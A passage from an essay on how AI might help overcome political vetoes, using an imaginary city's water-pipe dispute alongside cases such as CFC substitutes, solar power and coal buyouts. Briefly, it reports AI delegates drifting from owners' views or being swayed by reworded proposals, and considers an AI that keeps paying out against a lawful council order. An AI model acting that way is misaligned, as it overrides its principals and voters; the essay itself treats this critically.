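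Amodei makes this conditional on democracies having the most powerful AI and offering it to people in ways that autocrats can't block or censor, and he expects a long fight that the dissidents may lose. The city is easier in one respect, because a water gang can't censor the internet. But the gang's members may live on the same street as the residents, and a resident who speaks second when nobody else follows could be punished for it that night.

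An AI might use private conversations to count how many people want the pipes without revealing who they are, but only if people trusted it with an opinion that is dangerous to express. The count could also show that most residents would rather keep the tankers, and publishing that result would strengthen the blockers.

Olson described an obstacle other than fear. Households stay at home even when speaking out is safe, because each leaves the campaign to the others. Popović's methods partly address this by making participation enjoyable, which rewards only those who turn up. They are less suited to the dull work of attending budget meetings for three years.

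### A delegate for every citizen

Hall wants each citizen to have a tireless AI delegate that does the dull work of following politics. It could monitor council meetings and flag decisions that affect its owner, file comments on proposed rules, suggest how to vote, and track what elected representatives do between elections. He cites Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where newspapers covered American politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and the politicians worked harder.

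Delegates would almost completely remove one of Olson's obstacles, the effort of taking part. A gain of $60 a year may not be worth an evening at the council, but it is worth the 30 seconds a household would need to approve a comment from a delegate that had read the agenda. Households would then save only half a minute by leaving the campaign to their neighbours. They would still be tempted to do so when a campaign needs money, a strike or street protests, though delegates might help to organise conditional pledges.

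Hall has found several ways in which such delegates could fail:

- They can drift away from their owners' views. In one of Hall's experiments, agents that had to do repetitive, grinding tasks more often began to talk like aggrieved Marxists.
- Outsiders can fool them. An AI that advised on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse its recommendation.
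- They depend on the companies that run them. Hall asks whether a delegate would file a complaint against the company that built its model.
- They may be bad at making decisions together. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

In *Import AI 451* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagines politicians paying for campaigns designed to sway people's AI agents. If most households used the same model, a tanker operator who found the right wording could mislead them all at once, which would be much harder with a million separate readers.

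Hall treats these as design problems that researchers can solve by testing delegates where little is at stake. He may be right about some of them, since developers can train agents to resist misleading wording. The ownership problem seems harder, because solving it requires companies to give up some control over their products. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, among others, admits that companies often have little incentive to regulate themselves.

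He also accepts that many political problems come from conflicts of values and positions "that no amount of intelligence can undo." Delegates could make a million households as attentive as 500 tanker operators, which would give a council that wanted to be re-elected good reason to approve the pipes. But the operators would still lose $80,000 each, so they would keep looking for a court, a minister or a gang that could stop the work.

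## Making the solution cheaper or the veto irrelevant

A court, a minister or a gang can stop the water pipes because laying them takes permits and open trenches. If households could clean their own water cheaply enough, nobody would need to lay the pipes. Optimists such as Amodei expect greater capability to change what is politically feasible mainly in this way, by producing cheaper or different technologies that make the old dispute irrelevant.

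A new technology can help overcome political obstacles by lowering the cost of a solution that still needs approval, or by letting people adopt a solution individually, so that nobody has to approve it. Only individual adoption goes around a blocker, meaning that it reaches the goal without needing the blocker's consent.

### Cheaper pipes and household purifiers

Suppose better machines cut the cost of piped water in the imaginary city from $40 to $15 a year per household. Each household is then $85 better off instead of $60, and the city's net gain rises from $10 million to $35 million. The reform becomes much easier by Rodrik's rough measure, because $1.40 changes hands for every dollar the city gains, down from $5. If the machines also lay pipes without opening the street, the business owners no longer have a reason to object, but the tanker operators still lose as much as before.

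Now suppose that someone sells a household purifier that cleans dirty water from wells or old taps. Households that value clean water at $100 a year won't buy it for $150 a year. If the price falls to $40, each of them gains $60 by buying it, the same as from the pipes, and the council never has to vote. The purifier also avoids Olson's problem, because a household that buys one gets clean water whatever its neighbours do.

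Real households differ in what they would pay. If their valuations were spread evenly between zero and $200, a quarter of them would buy at $150, 80 percent at $40 and 95 percent at $10. If 49 percent buy purifiers, 490,000 households have clean water, even though the same share of residents wanting pipes might not get the city any. Early, richer buyers can also pay for the factories that later make the product cheap. Amodei notes that mobile phones began as a technology for the rich and improved so quickly that most people now own phones of similar quality.

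The purifier is still worse than the pipes in some ways. It doesn't carry water to the kitchen or supply a fire hydrant. The fifth of households that don't buy one at $40 are probably the poorest, and their better-off neighbours, who now have clean water, may lose interest in campaigning for pipes.

### When the sellers fight back

Fukuyama's water sellers are armed, and once they noticed they were losing customers, they could attack households that own purifiers. Suppose a household would count a smashed purifier and a beating as a $1,000 loss. A purifier leaves the household $60 a year better off, so it would not buy one if the yearly risk of an attack were above 6 percent. To create that risk for a million owners, the sellers would need to carry out 60,000 attacks a year, or 120 for each of the 500 operators. With only 1,000 owners, 60 attacks would be enough. A new technology is therefore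 easiest to suppress while few people have it, and a rapid fall in price gives it some protection by helping it spread quickly.

The sellers might prefer to get purifiers banned. If every purifier arrives through one port, they need to win over only the customs office. A ban is harder to enforce if local workshops can make purifiers out of clay and charcoal, because officials would have to search people's homes.

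So a cheap alternative will work only if the blockers can't stop it at any stage, from the factory to the kitchen. A superintelligence could design the product with this in mind, for instance by using parts that nobody can easily monopolise. But an aligned AI would not help people evade a lawful ban, and some bans are justified, such as those that keep fake purifiers off the market.

### Did substitutes save the ozone layer?

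The best-known success of a substitute technology is the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and within a decade it had fallen by more than 80 percent. According to the World Meteorological Organization, the phase-out of all the substances the treaty controls is over 99 percent complete.

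One popular explanation is that the treaty succeeded because substitutes already existed. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont, the largest producer, identified the replacement HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the signing. If this explanation is right, invention removed the political obstacle, much as the purifier would.

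Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the 1987 Montreal Protocol led to more work on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 promising substitutes, and compared them with mentions of industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents or articles on the substitutes appeared before 1987, and their number was not growing. The treaty then raised the number of patents by about 400 percent, or by about 135 percent with a different method of comparison.

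Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable, patents should have jumped immediately, because any firm that waited risked losing the rights to a competitor. Chemists had known most of these molecules on paper for decades, but companies still had to find out whether they were poisonous and how to make them work in each kind of machine.

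Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that producers also expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. In the early 1980s, when the scientific case against CFCs looked weaker and the threat of regulation receded, DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives because customers would not have paid for them. Like a purifier at $150, the substitutes needed a law to create a market for them.

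The largest blocker's interest did change. Smith (1998) describes how DuPont led the industry's opposition to CFC controls from 1975 to 1986 and then lobbied for a binding treaty. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, while the substitutes were difficult to make and were expected to bring higher margins with fewer competitors. Companies that used CFCs had little reason to resist, because the chemicals were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If the CFC in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a tenfold price rise would add only $18.

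Profit probably wasn't the only reason. British scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont's managers expected strict American rules if they did nothing. According to a 2011 article in the environmental magazine Grist, the industry cautiously supported controls in August 1986 because of the scientific evidence, not because alternatives were available. DuPont did not announce that it would phase out CFCs altogether until March 1988, after the signing, according to INSEAD's business school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026).

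These accounts fit together fairly well. Promising molecules made a modest treaty acceptable, and the treaty gave companies a reason to turn the molecules into products, which then made stricter rules cheaper. The 1987 agreement required a cut of only 50 percent by 1998, but amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned it into a complete ban. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government could not gain by leaving the cuts to others. A superintelligence might have found and tested the substitutes in months, but in 1982 nobody would have bought them.

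The recovery is slow and uneven. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

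The HFCs used as substitutes do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to negotiate another agreement in 2016 to reduce them.

### Solar panels and batteries

Economists have long recommended a price on carbon emissions as the cheapest way to limit climate change. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990. By 2025, about 80 carbon taxes and trading systems covered only about 28 percent of the world's emissions, often at low prices. Coverage is still growing. *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (Friedman, 2026) cites Singapore's carbon tax and China's recent extension of its trading system to steel, cement and aluminium.

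Clean technology has advanced much faster. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010, and the price of battery packs has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2010. Solar power's share of the world's electricity rose from almost zero in 2010 to about 7 percent in 2024.

Cheaper technology can get around a political deadlock, as solar panels did in Pakistan. In 2024 the country imported about 17 gigawatts of them, a huge amount for its income. Families and factories bought them because grid power was expensive and unreliable, and they could do so without waiting for reform of the power companies. The government then taxed imported panels and moved to cut what it pays for surplus rooftop power, partly because the grid was losing the customers who paid for it. These measures slow new purchases but leave the installed panels in place.

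Politics helped make solar panels cheap. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, and China later supported enormous factories. But a few willing governments were enough to lower the price of panels for everyone, including countries that had never agreed to do anything about the climate, whereas a global carbon price would need nearly all governments to take part.

Even so, the world's fossil fuel emissions reached a record in 2025. Much of the new clean power has met growing demand without replacing coal. An existing coal plant is hard to displace because its owner has already paid to build it, so new solar power has to cost less than the plant's fuel and upkeep, which is harder than costing less than a new coal plant. This partly explains the puzzle, raised by O'Neill and colleagues, of why renewables have not replaced fossil fuels even where they are already cheaper.

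### Weight-loss drugs

Obesity is more a case of collective unwillingness than of obstruction by vested interests. For decades doctors told people to eat less and exercise more, but obesity rates kept rising. In the main trial of the drug semaglutide for weight loss, all participants received advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, those who also took the drug had lost about 15 percent of their weight, compared with 2.4 percent for those who got a placebo.

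The drug reduces appetite, so people need much less willpower to follow the same advice. In Gallup's surveys, about 12 percent of American adults were using such injections in 2025, and the share with obesity had fallen from 39.9 percent in 2022 to 37 percent. Respondents reported their own weight, and the surveys can't prove that the drugs caused the decline, but the decline is striking after decades of increases. Snack and soft drink makers had good commercial reasons to dislike these drugs but no obvious way to stop patients from taking them.

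People who stop taking semaglutide typically regain about two thirds of the lost weight within a year, so the problem returns if the supply or the money runs out. The drug's US list price was over $1,000 a month for years, and whether public insurance should pay for it is still a collective decision.

### Mobile phones in Africa

In 2001 Nigeria had roughly half a million working telephone lines for more than 120 million people, and customers of the state telephone company could wait years for a connection. By 2025 the country had about 170 million active mobile lines, although many people have more than one. Amodei cites mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa as a technology that spread through the market without needing philanthropy.

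Mobile phones made the old company's wires unnecessary, but the government still had to agree once, because mobile networks need radio frequencies, which the state controls. Nigeria had a good reason to let competitors in, since it auctioned licences in 2001 for $285 million each. Ethiopia could have bought the same equipment but protected its state monopoly, and the first private competitor opened there only in 2022.

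### Technologies that stayed blocked

Nuclear power is a proven technology that causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, but its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent in 2024. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Taiwan did the same in May 2025. Three months later, nearly three quarters of voters in a Taiwanese referendum supported restarting a plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

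High costs, as well as opposition, have contributed to the decline. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia had local and federal support, but they opened seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. Cost and politics are hard to separate because safety rules and lawsuits lengthen construction, which adds to the interest on the loans. A better reactor design might lower the cost, but it would still need a license and a site.

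Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children. In principle, farmers could adopt it one by one, since its developers planned to let poor farmers save and replant the seed free of charge. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for planting, but a court halted its cultivation there in April 2024 after Greenpeace, a farmers' group and others petitioned against it.

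Activists caused only part of the delay to Golden Rice, though its supporters often blame them for all of it. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, and breeders spent years getting later versions to yield as much as ordinary rice. Opponents were able to hold up the seed, however cheap it was, because regulators and courts had to clear it before farmers could legally plant it.

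The polio vaccine shows even more clearly that low cost is not enough. A dose of the oral vaccine costs well under a dollar and takes seconds to give. Wild polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year in 1988, and Amodei counts it among the diseases that campaigns have nearly eradicated. But wild polio cases rose from 6 in 2021 to 99 in 2024, before falling to about 40 in 2025, nearly all in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Militants in Pakistan have killed many vaccinators and the police who guard them, and the Taliban have restricted house-to-house campaigns in Afghanistan. Some parents also distrust the vaccine and refuse it, and the CIA added to their distrust by using a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden.

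Each child can take the vaccine separately, but eradication fails unless almost every child does. If 95 percent of children in a district must be immune and 8 percent of families refuse, the virus can keep circulating however cheap the vaccine becomes. A purifier works for its owner even if nobody else has one. A vaccine that spread by itself from child to child could get around refusal, but only by treating children whose parents had said no.

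Making housing cheaper to build would change little where the law limits how many homes can be built. Many American cities allow only detached houses on most residential land. Suppose a city permits only 1,000 new homes a year, and because they are scarce, each sells for $900,000, including $400,000 in construction costs. If robots halve the cost of construction, the city still gets 1,000 homes and buyers still bid $900,000 for each. The $200,000 saved on each home goes to the owners of the building plots.

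Changes in the law have done more. In October 2025 California allowed taller apartment buildings near major public transport stops, overriding many local limits. Technology may help indirectly, because people whose jobs allow remote work can avoid the veto by moving to places where building is easier.

### What separates the two groups

| Case | Who has to agree | Does each site need a permit? | Could established interests profit? | What people feared |
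|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC substitutes | Governments, through a treaty | No | Yes, the largest producers | The old product |
| Solar panels and batteries | Each buyer | Only large plants | Mostly not | Little |
| Weight-loss drugs | A regulator once, then doctor and patient | No | Not food companies | Side effects |
| Mobile phones | The government once, then each buyer | Masts only | Yes, governments sold licences | Little |
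| Nuclear power | Regulators and politicians, for every plant | Yes | Some power companies | Accidents and waste |
| Golden Rice | Regulators and courts in each country | For field trials | Hardly anyone | Genetic engineering |
| Polio eradication | Nearly every family, and whoever controls the area | No | Hardly anyone | Vaccines and vaccinators |
| New housing | Local planners, for every building | Yes | Landowners, but rarely neighbours | Traffic, lower house prices |

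Letting people adopt a solution individually helps, but it doesn't fully explain which solutions succeed. CFC substitutes succeeded through a collective decision, and polio vaccination has stalled even though each family decides for itself. Profit for incumbents was decisive for CFC substitutes, but solar panels spread without it. In all the successes, supporters needed permission from few people or needed it only once. After Nigeria licensed mobile phones, millions of people bought them, whereas a nuclear industry has to win approval again at every site.

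If a power line must cross ten districts and each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 11 percent. The chances multiply, as they did for the council, the mayor and the minister.

Visible risk also matters, and it can help or hinder a solution. A nuclear accident is easier to picture than the much larger number of deaths from coal smoke. With CFCs, people feared the existing product, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a "hole" drew public attention in a way that a gradual decline in ozone could not have.

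Eight cases can only suggest a pattern, especially since everyone already knows how they turned out. If the pattern holds, the water purifier has good prospects. It needs no land and works for a single household, and few people would find it frightening. The operators might do what DuPont did. They have trucks and know every customer, so some could sell and service purifiers for a living, although they would probably earn less than before.

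### Local opposition

Large clean-energy projects need land, and people nearby may oppose them. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI would bring triumphs such as "fixing the climate". Temple (2024) replied in MIT Technology Review that Altman misunderstood the problem, and that no algorithm solves local opposition to building things. Residents who don't want a wind farm or a power line near their homes usually understand the plan well. AI companies now face similar opposition when they try to build data centres.

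Amodei expects better technology to make many objections moot. This is in effect a reply to Temple, though Amodei did not intend it as one. He expects remedies for climate change, such as clean energy, machines that remove carbon from the air, and lab-grown meat, to become cheaper and less disruptive.

Making a solution cheaper can answer objections about cost. A resident who opposes solar power because it raises bills has no complaint left once it lowers them. But lower costs don't help with someone who objects to how solar farms look, and may even make matters worse by encouraging developers to propose more of them. Making projects less disruptive would help more with these objections. Solar panels on a roof need no open land, and engineers can roughly double the capacity of some power lines by hanging better cables on the existing towers, which avoids much of the fight over a new route.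 A superintelligence could look for many more such designs and for sites where few people would mind. Temple is right that no algorithm will make neighbours like a power line, but a superintelligence might reduce the number of new lines needed.

Lab-grown meat is a less encouraging example. Italy banned its sale in 2023 and Florida in 2024, when it was still far too expensive to take business from farmers and had almost no customers who would miss it. The water sellers could likewise suppress the purifier most easily before it had many customers.

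### Waiting as an excuse

Hope for a future technology can itself become an obstacle. Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, imagines people in 2035 asking a superintelligence that cost $15 trillion how to stop global warming. It repeats their own researchers' advice to invest more than $6 trillion a year in climate action, and adds that the job has become harder because they waited. Friedman calls climate change a "willpower problem". Heiman (2026), in *Don’t Wait for AI to “Fix” the Climate Crisis*, makes a similar argument and adds that even with a perfect recipe for a nuclear reactor, it would take decades to build working power stations. Temple objects to the related suggestion that AI's heavy electricity use hardly matters today because AI will later supply abundant clean power.

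None of the three shows that a government has put off a climate policy because it expects AI to solve the problem. But a finance minister who doesn't want to pay for pipes would have a reason to wait if a cheap purifier may arrive in five years. Friedman also goes too far in saying that a superintelligence could not solve the problem after the planet passes certain tipping points, even if it delivered nuclear fusion. Removing carbon from the air might still limit the damage, although it would not quickly restore a melted ice sheet.

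The harm from waiting for a purifier depends on how likely the city was to approve pipes in the meantime. If a city has a 2.7 percent chance of approving pipes in any year, stopping the campaign for five years gives up a 13 percent chance of approval in that time. If the yearly chance is 21.6 percent, it gives up a 70 percent chance. The promise of a purifier therefore does the most harm in cities close to an agreement, and little in those where the minister will never give way.

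The history of CFCs gives another reason not to wait. In the 1970s DuPont told Congress that it was safe to delay regulation for two or three years until the science was clearer, yet it dropped its research on substitutes once the pressure eased. A purifier that costs less than tanker water can find buyers without a law, but a substitute that costs more than the product it replaces may never reach the market unless a government acts first. Carbon removal has the same problem, since hardly anyone would buy it unless a government required it or paid for it.

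## Paying and bargaining with those who would lose

If no cheap purifier becomes available, the imaginary city could offer opponents money in return for their consent, which economists call a side payment. The households' gain of $60 million a year would cover the tanker operators' loss of $40 million and the utility workers' loss of $10 million.

The economist Ronald Coase made the best-known case for deals of this kind in 1960. He argued that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which rights, people will agree on whatever creates the most value in total, no matter who holds the rights at the start. Suppose the operators and workers have a right to stop the pipes. The households can buy that right for between $50 million and $60 million a year. If the households have a right to the pipes instead, the operators and workers would have to pay them at least $60 million a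 year to give it up, and they won't, because the pipes would cost them only $50 million. The city gets its pipes either way, but the households are at least $50 million a year richer if they hold the right.

### Cheap negotiators

Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive. Someone has to find everyone affected, learn what they want, agree on terms and check that people keep to them. If this cost $25 a year per household, the total would be $25 million, more than the deal is worth.

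Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, expects AI to remove most of this cost. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains with other people's agents. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could set a price for diesel trucks to use the street, and a truck's agent would either pay it or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting more pollution. Krier thinks work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. ARIA, a British government research agency, has taken up the idea. In a programme thesis for the agency, Obadia (2026) describes agents that would cheaply negotiate agreements for people and check that others keep them.

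Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), also expect agents to make bargaining much easier, but they are less sure that everyone will benefit. Their analysis leaves out superintelligence. They give the example of job applications, which AI has made so easy to write that employers may receive too many to judge properly. A city offering compensation could have the same problem. If making a claim takes no effort, every shop near a trench and every seller of bottled water might submit one.

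### What each operator would really lose

The example has so far assumed that everyone in the imaginary city knows what the operators would lose. In a real city, only the operators know how full their trucks are and what other work they could find. Suppose their losses range evenly from $40,000 to $120,000 a year, still averaging $80,000. A council that needs all 500 to agree, and can't tell how much each would lose, has to offer everyone $120,000. That costs $60 million, or $70 million with the workers' $10 million. The households would be $10 million worse off than without pipes, so the deal fails, even though the pipes would still benefit the city as a whole.

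Now suppose a mediator can estimate each operator's loss to within $5,000. It can offer each operator the estimate plus $5,000, which always covers the loss. The average offer is then about $85,000, and the deal succeeds.

| What the mediator knows | Average offer | Operators and workers together | Left for the households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | $120,000 | $70 million | −$10 million |
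| Each loss to within $20,000 | $100,000 | $60 million | Nothing |
| Each loss to within $5,000 | $85,000 | $52.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Each loss exactly | $80,000 | $50 million | $10 million |

The estimates only have to be accurate to within $20,000, which may not take a superintelligence. An AI system could base them on fuel purchases, traffic cameras and the prices customers report. The operators could also use AI to invent invoices or make half-empty trucks look busy. Shahidi and colleagues expect shoppers' AI agents to withhold information to get better prices, and the operators would have much more to gain from deception. To counter this, the mediator could rely on records from before anyone had heard of the plan, which would also stop people from buying a tanker just to collect the compensation.

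Honest operators might also object. A city that can estimate a business's earnings to within $5,000 can tax it more heavily, and a corrupt official could use the estimate to decide how large a bribe to demand.

### Two theorems about private information

A better negotiating procedure can't fully replace this knowledge. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a sale between one buyer and one seller, who each know what the item is worth to themselves but not to the other. They assumed that the two values are independent and that nobody can be sure in advance whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does. They proved that no bargaining procedure can then make every worthwhile sale happen if both sides are free to walk away, both will misstate their value when it benefits them, and no outsider contributes money.

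Suppose the city wants to buy out one operator. The operator's loss could be anything from zero to $100,000, and so could the benefit to the city. A deal is worth making half the time. But the operator asks for more than the true loss and the city offers less than the true benefit, so they miss some good deals. Under the best possible procedure, they agree only when the benefit exceeds the loss by at least $25,000, which happens 28 percent of the time. The good deals they miss are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84 percent of the possible gains.

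George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every member of a group can refuse a deal, the chance of agreement under any voluntary procedure without outside money falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows that the deal is worthwhile. In the water city, the households have $50 million left after compensating the workers, or $100,000 for each operator. If they offer every operator that amount, each has a 75 percent chance of accepting. The chance that all of them accept is 24 percent for five operators, 0.3 percent for 20, and effectively zero for 500.

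No other voluntary scheme would do much better. One operator who claims $120,000 instead of $60,000 adds about a tenth of a percent to the total bill, which hardly affects whether the deal goes through. All 500 operators can reason this way, so the city gets honest answers only if it pays each of them almost as much as the largest loss any one operator could have.

A superintelligence could weaken one assumption behind both theorems, that nobody else knows how much a person stands to lose. People would still have the right to refuse, and a superintelligence would not by itself bring in outside money.

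### Holding out for more

Full information doesn't guarantee a deal either. Suppose everyone knows an operator would lose exactly $80,000. The operator can still demand $1 million, because the pipes can't go ahead without the operator's signature and the households have $10 million to spare. The households would still gain if ten operators did this, but an eleventh would wipe out their gain. Economists call this the holdout problem.

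Krier proposes that people in this position pool their agents in a club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that members would not benefit from exaggerating, because it wouldn't raise their own payment and might make the deal fail. This could work if the city needed only most of the operators to accept, but if it needs all of them, the common price has to satisfy the one who would lose the most, so the city would again have to pay $120,000 each.

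He also suggests charging people a yearly percentage of whatever price they name. At 10 percent, an operator who inflated a $60,000 price to $120,000 would pay an extra $6,000 a year. Another of his proposals would make any group that vetoes a project compensate everyone who loses by the veto. These rules might well work, but they change who holds the rights, so somebody would first have to impose them on the operators, some of whom are armed and may pay no taxes.

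The city could also let the operators vote and bind them all to the majority's decision. An offer of $80,000 would satisfy half of them and cost only $40 million, but the other half would lose up to $40,000 a year each without having agreed.

AI might even make people hold out for longer. Shahidi and colleagues point out that economists usually expect bargainers to settle because their time is valuable. An AI agent needs only computing power, so it can keep many negotiations going for months. If both sides have such agents, the city could face a long deadlock.

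Paying violent opponents creates a different problem, because a city that pays one gang to leave the pipe layers alone gives other gangs a reason to threaten them.

### Could AI make promises binding?

Even a perfectly priced deal can fail if the operators expect a later council to stop paying. This is the commitment problem, and Krier accepts that it applies to his own proposal. He answers that public records and automated audits would make cheating politically damaging. That would help if voters wanted the council to keep its word, but in the water city each household would save $50 a year if the council stopped paying.

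The city could avoid the problem by paying in advance. At 8 percent interest, $625 million invested today yields $50 million a year forever. The council could borrow that sum and pay the operators and workers before digging any trenches. The operators would no longer have to trust the council. The lenders would, but they have more power over the council because the city will want to borrow again. The council would still have to trust the operators not to come back.

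Paying in stages limks how much either side can gain by cheating. If the city has ten districts, it could compensate the operators for one district and lay the pipes there before starting on the next. A council that cheated on the third payment would lose the operators' cooperation in the remaining districts. Either side could still gain by cheating at the last district, but only a tenth of the money would be at stake. AI could make such schemes more practical by checking cheaply, every day, that the water is running and that nobody has damaged the pipes. An automatic account could release the money as long as both sides kept to the terms.

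A later council could still pass a law to seize the account. To prevent this, the city would have to give the money to an AI that would keep paying even if the council ordered it to stop. This conflicts with what people want from an aligned AI, because if a newly elected council lawfully cancelled the payments, the AI could keep the promise only by taking the decision away from the voters. Such an AI would also protect a corrupt deal as firmly as a fair one. The conflict is smaller where a constitution already forbids the government to take property without compensation, because an AI that refused to stop the payments would then be following the law, as a judge would.

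Governments sometimes undo their predecessors' agreements. *EPA rips up Obama-era deal to shutter Wyoming coal plant* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled an agreement to close a coal plant. The plant's owner, PacifiCorp, said it had to meet growing demand from data centres. Apparently neither party still wanted the deal, and the people who would have breathed cleaner air had not signed it. An automatic account wouldn't have helped them unless they had a right to enforce the closure.

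### A bargain worth $85 trillion

The largest side payment that economists have seriously costed would end the use of coal. *The Great Carbon Arbitrage* (Adrian, Bolton and Kleinnijenhuis, 2022) estimates that a worldwide phase-out would avoid about 1,425 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. At $80 of damage per tonne, near the low end of the estimates the paper draws on, the benefit would be $114 trillion. Replacing coal with renewables and compensating the coal companies would cost $29 trillion in today's money, leaving the world $85 trillion better off.

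Almost all of the $29 trillion is for building wind and solar power. The coal companies' lost profits come to $50 billion. Adding retraining and five years of lost wages for coal workers raises the figure to $331 billion, or about 0.3 percent of the benefit.

The total depends on many assumptions. Including batteries, other storage and new power lines lowers the net gain to $61 trillion. *A Coasian Bargain*, a short summary of an earlier version, puts it at $78 trillion. The economists also value a tonne avoided in 2090 at $80, the same as one avoided in 2030, while discounting later costs. This exaggerates the gain unless the damage from each tonne rises over time. Still, the phase-out would be worthwhile unless the estimated benefit were about four times too high.

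Adrian and colleagues find it "astonishing" that the world has not taken up such a bargain. One explanation they offer is that governments didn't know how large the benefits were. But these economists estimated the benefits in 2022, and there is still no global deal. This suggests that missing information is not the main obstacle, so AI may not help much by calculating the benefits.

Their own figures suggest another reason. Africa would spend $2.3 trillion on replacing its coal and gain only $0.2 trillion from its own lower emissions, while North America would gain $7.2 trillion. North America could pay Africa's whole bill and still come out far ahead, but other regions would benefit too, so each would rather someone else paid, just like Olson's households. The benefits are also mostly avoided future damage, such as from floods, which gives finance ministers no money to spend.

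Adrian and colleagues recommend separate deals with the nine countries that account for about 85 percent of the avoidable emissions. One of their examples was Indonesia, to which rich countries had promised $20 billion in 2022. Separate deals fit Mailath and Postlewaite's result, since small groups agree more easily.

### What happened in Indonesia

The centrepiece of that deal was Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt coal plant on Java that was due to close in 2035, seven years early. Indonesia dropped the plan in December 2025. According to Mongabay's *Indonesia backs away from coal exit test case* (2026), the government said the plant was fairly new and cleaner than others, and that officials would look for an older one to close. The state electricity company also expected to pay about $3.8 billion in penalties over five years, because it buys power from private plants under contracts that can last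 30 years.

Closing coal plants early would give Indonesia an overall gain to share out. A Jakarta research institute estimates the benefits at up to four times the costs when effects on people's health are included. But the government was waiting for foreign money, while the foreign donors expected Indonesia to contribute too. A better mediator might have helped the two sides agree on how to split the cost.

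Other obstacles were harder to bargain away. Indonesia makes mines sell coal to power stations below the market price, which keeps the plants profitable and therefore expensive to buy out. A carbon tax would make them cheaper to close, but the government has repeatedly postponed the one it first planned for 2022. Tata Mustasya, who runs an Indonesian campaign group, told Mongabay that some policymakers also own power plants. These owners can influence how much the state would have to pay them to close their plants. Coase's argument assumes that rights are settled before the bargaining starts, but in Indonesia the sellers help to settle them. The Jakarta Post's *The broken promise of coal transition finance* (2026) describes the wider scheme as the most ambitious attempt to get countries off coal, which makes the failure of its test case more discouraging.

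### Where governments do pay

Compensation for closing coal is more common than this failure suggests. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found that 24 countries had compensation policies, worth about $209 billion in all. Germany alone planned to spend $66 billion. Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious promise to close it had such a policy. This suggests that governments rarely attempt a difficult closure without compensation, though it doesn't prove that the payments made the promises possible.

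The countries with both a closing date and a compensation policy have only about 16 percent of the world's coal power. They plan to pay $209 billion, nearly two thirds of what Adrian and colleagues estimated all the world's coal companies and workers would lose in profits and wages. The figures aren't fully comparable, since the $209 billion includes some money for renewables, but much of the rest goes to people whom the estimate leaves out. Excluding the deals with Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, 65 percent of the money is for developing coal regions and 23 percent is for companies. Only 6 percent goes directly to workers, through unemployment support and retraining. Local governments can apparently demand a lot of money for their consent.

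Donors had also firmly committed only $25 billion of the $107 billion in planned payments that Nacke and colleagues count for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa. Similar payments to China and India, for a phase-out fast enough to meet the Paris climate targets, would cost about as much as all the world's official development aid.

One way to raise more money is to sell the benefit. IFR reports that the energy company ACEN is exploring whether it could close a coal plant in the Philippines by 2030 by selling "transition credits", which other companies would buy to claim the avoided emissions. AI could help check that such a plant would have kept running without the credits, though the owner has an incentive to say that it would.

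### AI as mediator and delegate

Researchers have tested AI as a mediator in political discussions. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Participants write down their opinions on an issue, the AI drafts a statement that the whole group might accept, and the participants criticise the draft so that the AI can improve it. In a large British study, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

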